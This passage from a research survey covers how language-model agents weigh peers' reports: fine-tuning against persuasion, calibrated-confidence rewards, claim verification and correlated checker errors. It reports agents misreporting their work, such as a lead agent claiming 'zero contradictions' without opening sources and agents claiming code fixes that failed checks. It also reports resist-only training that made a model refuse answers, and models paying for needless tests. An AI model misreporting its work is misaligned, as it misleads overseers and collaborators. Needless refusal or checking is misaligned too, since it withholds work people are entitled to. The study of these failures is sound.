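Supervised fine-tuning improved the models' own answers but made them much easier to mislead. Across all five models, it lowered resistance by about 16 points and raised the share of errors corrected by about 7 points. Llama-3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its errors when the other players gave the right answer, up from 44.1%. But the fine-tuned models often did worse than before when the other players gave plausible wrong answers. They seem to have learned mainly to follow the other players.

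After reinforcement learning, the models corrected more errors, while their average resistance stayed within a point of its original level. This suggests better discrimination, though some of the gain probably has another source. The trained models had learned to reason before answering, even though the test prompt asked only for an answer, so they may have corrected errors by working out the questions themselves.

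The last two rows of the table are more informative about peers because both versions of the model were equally accurate alone. When other players were present, accuracy fell by 4 points for the version that had trained with other players and by 13 for the version that had not. The first version apparently learned something about handling peers as well as about reasoning. It would still have been more accurate if it had ignored them, perhaps because each player in KAIROS is right only about a third of the time.

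A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, finds that larger models resist social influence better and benefit from instructions, while smaller ones need carefully configured reinforcement learning to improve.

### Training on both kinds of error

An earlier method addressed both errors during training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, for example one that accepted the other's view and one that resisted it, and the discussion branched from each. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus all the points that later replies earned on its branch. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well without containing an answer, if later replies gave the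 right one.

The researchers trained models on pairs of alternative replies to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair. That reply kept a right answer in some pairs and gave up a wrong one in others. They compared training on equal numbers of both kinds of pair with training on only one kind. They again tested the models on dialogues in which half of the speakers were right and half were wrong.

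| Model | Training | Keeps the right answer | Adopts the right answer | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.4 |
| | accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 0.2 |
| | resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | not meaningful |
| | balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 27.1% | 59.2% | −0.4 |
| | balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 25.3% | 65.6% | −0.3 |
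| | balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 0.3 |

Balanced training raised discrimination in all three models. In both Llama models it improved resistance without reducing receptivity, which few of the prompts and filters achieved. Training only to resist, by contrast, made the 70B model reject nearly all corrections. In some runs the model also learned to refuse to answer at all, which lowered even its score for keeping right answers.

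A test of resistance alone would have wrongly favoured training only to resist over balanced training. On a separate set of questions where an adversary argued for misinformation, the 70B model adopted the misinformation 61% of the time before either kind of training, 15% after training only to resist, and 23% after balanced training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced 8B model chose between its current answer and a proposed one. The probabilities it gave the two answers predicted 96% of its choices, and how confident either speaker sounded had no significant effect. In effect, the model had learned to run a coherence check and act on the result. The 70B model judged answers from much weaker models, whose errors would be easier to spot than those of equally able peers, so the test may have made its check look more reliable than it is.

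Balanced training also helped when models worked in pairs. When a 70B model without this training discussed trivia with an 8B model, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model answered first, because it then also received the first objection and often changed its answer. Balanced training nearly removed the effect of order and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

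More recently, *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose which peers each debater sees and how it should respond to them. It reports better performance with fewer tokens, but overall performance doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

### Reports that come with a probability

A hearer could judge a report more easily if the speaker said how likely it was to be right. Models' stated confidence is often unreliable, so Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to make it accurate. Each agent attaches a probability c to its answer and receives a separate reward for it:

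confidence reward = 1 − (Y − c)²

Here Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that says 0.9 earns 0.99 when right but only 0.19 when wrong. If its answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, it earns the most on average by saying 0.7, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

Fan and colleagues then froze the first agent and trained a second one on its real reports, including the uncertain and mistaken ones. To see where the second agent used the probability, they removed it from the report and measured how much the chance of each word in the agent's response changed. In training, they gave extra weight to the words whose chances changed most, so the agent learned more from its decisions about whether to accept the report or search again.

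Without calibrated probabilities, two trained agents answering research questions in sequence averaged about 47.5% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for one trained agent working alone. Fan and colleagues report that adding the probabilities improved accuracy over both arrangements, and that changing the first agent's probability changed what the second agent did. The receiving agent can use calibrated probabilities to decide which reports to check, which it can't do with a general warning. However, this depends on a cooperative speaker, since a seller's agent could attach a probability of 0.95 to any claim.

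### Checking the claim itself

An agent that can check a claim by opening the source or running the program needs to rely much less on its view of the speaker. But agents seldom seem to check without prompting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined records of agent teams and found no case of an agent refetching a source to check a peer's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that a peer had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

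Even a simple check can catch many faulty claims. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten cases in which agents in a working system claimed to have fixed a fault in some code. A simple program looked for the named piece of code and the place where the rest of the system was supposed to use it. Four claims failed, but in two of these cases the agent had given the wrong location, so some of the faults may have been fixed. A manager who rejected every claim that failed the check could therefore lose real fixes.

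A verifier can reduce this second error if it can postpone its decision, because it can then accept a true claim whose evidence arrives late. In *Gamma* (2026), a system for robots that must remember what they have done, a verifier compares each claim with camera images and can accept, correct, reject or postpone it. If an agent reports that the robot has pressed a button, but the button is still visible in every frame, the verifier postpones the claim and the robot tries again. Once the button disappears under the gripper, the verifier accepts the claim.

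A good record can directly settle claims about what an agent did. *PCM* (2026) is a protocol for messages that carry proof of their claims. Its test cases include rejecting a claim of approval when the agent approved its own action, and a claim to have written a file when the file's digital fingerprint doesn't match. Such proofs establish where a message came from and what happened, but not whether an opinion or a forecast is right. They would have helped in the AI Village by tracing the notes about a mailing list back to o3.

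A failed check is also more useful when the agent learns what failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied coding agents that had misunderstood what they were building and could not tell. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. An agent that is told only that something is wrong tends to repeat its misunderstanding because it has no new information, and a named failing test gives it evidence against that misunderstanding. When one agent delegates the work to another, the test results have to reach the agent that wrote the code.

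### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. A check is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does and is expected to prevent a larger loss than the check itself causes. Suppose an agent loses 10 points by acting on a false report and 0.5 points by running a perfect check. If the peer is right 80% of the time, acting without a check loses 2 points on average, so the agent should check. If the peer is right 97% of the time, the expected loss is 0.3 points, so the agent should skip the check. Track records are therefore useful even when the agent can verify every claim, because they help it decide which peers' claims to check.

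Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested models on 324 scenarios they wrote, in which a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The rules and costs were explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3%, and Qwen3.8-27B in 56.5%.

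Most models tested their partners too often. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Gemini 3.8 Flash paid for a test 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in all, and 61 of these would have been useless even for free, because no result could have led to a better decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

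The models often responded to evidence but used it cautiously. In one pair of scenarios, the best choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after failure. They could tell a good partner from a bad one but overpaid for protection against both, which in signal detection terms is a problem with the threshold rather than with discrimination. Telling models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios corrected some errors but introduced others.

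These results seem to conflict with the finding that agents in teams never reopened a source. The results may differ because Chu and Huang listed checking among the available actions and told agents what they would have to give up to do it, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to think of checking itself. If so, adding a checking step to the workflow could help more than telling agents to be suspicious, as long as something limits how often they use it.

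### A checker that makes the same mistakes

Asking another model to review a claim is the easiest check to set up, but it may add little. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, models that reviewed a finished program barely beat chance at judging whether it was correct. A reviewer that reads the same request as the programmer can misunderstand it in the same way.

The harm from shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a peer answers 100 four-option questions and gets 80 right. An equally accurate checker then answers the same questions, and the agent accepts the peer's answer if the two match.

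| Checker | Right answers confirmed | Wrong answers confirmed | Chance that a confirmed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 64 | about 1 | 98% |
| Repeats half of the peer's errors | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Repeats all of them | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The checker in the last row never rejects a right answer, but its verdicts give the agent no information. The checker in the middle row could mislead an operator more, because it catches half of the errors and may seem to be working well, while one in eight of the answers it confirms is still wrong.

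Using a checker from another developer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the peer's. It is better to give the checker evidence that the peer didn't use. For example, a copy of the same model that runs the program can catch a fault it would have missed when reading the code, because the output doesn't depend on how either copy interprets the code. But if the same model also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program, which will then pass.
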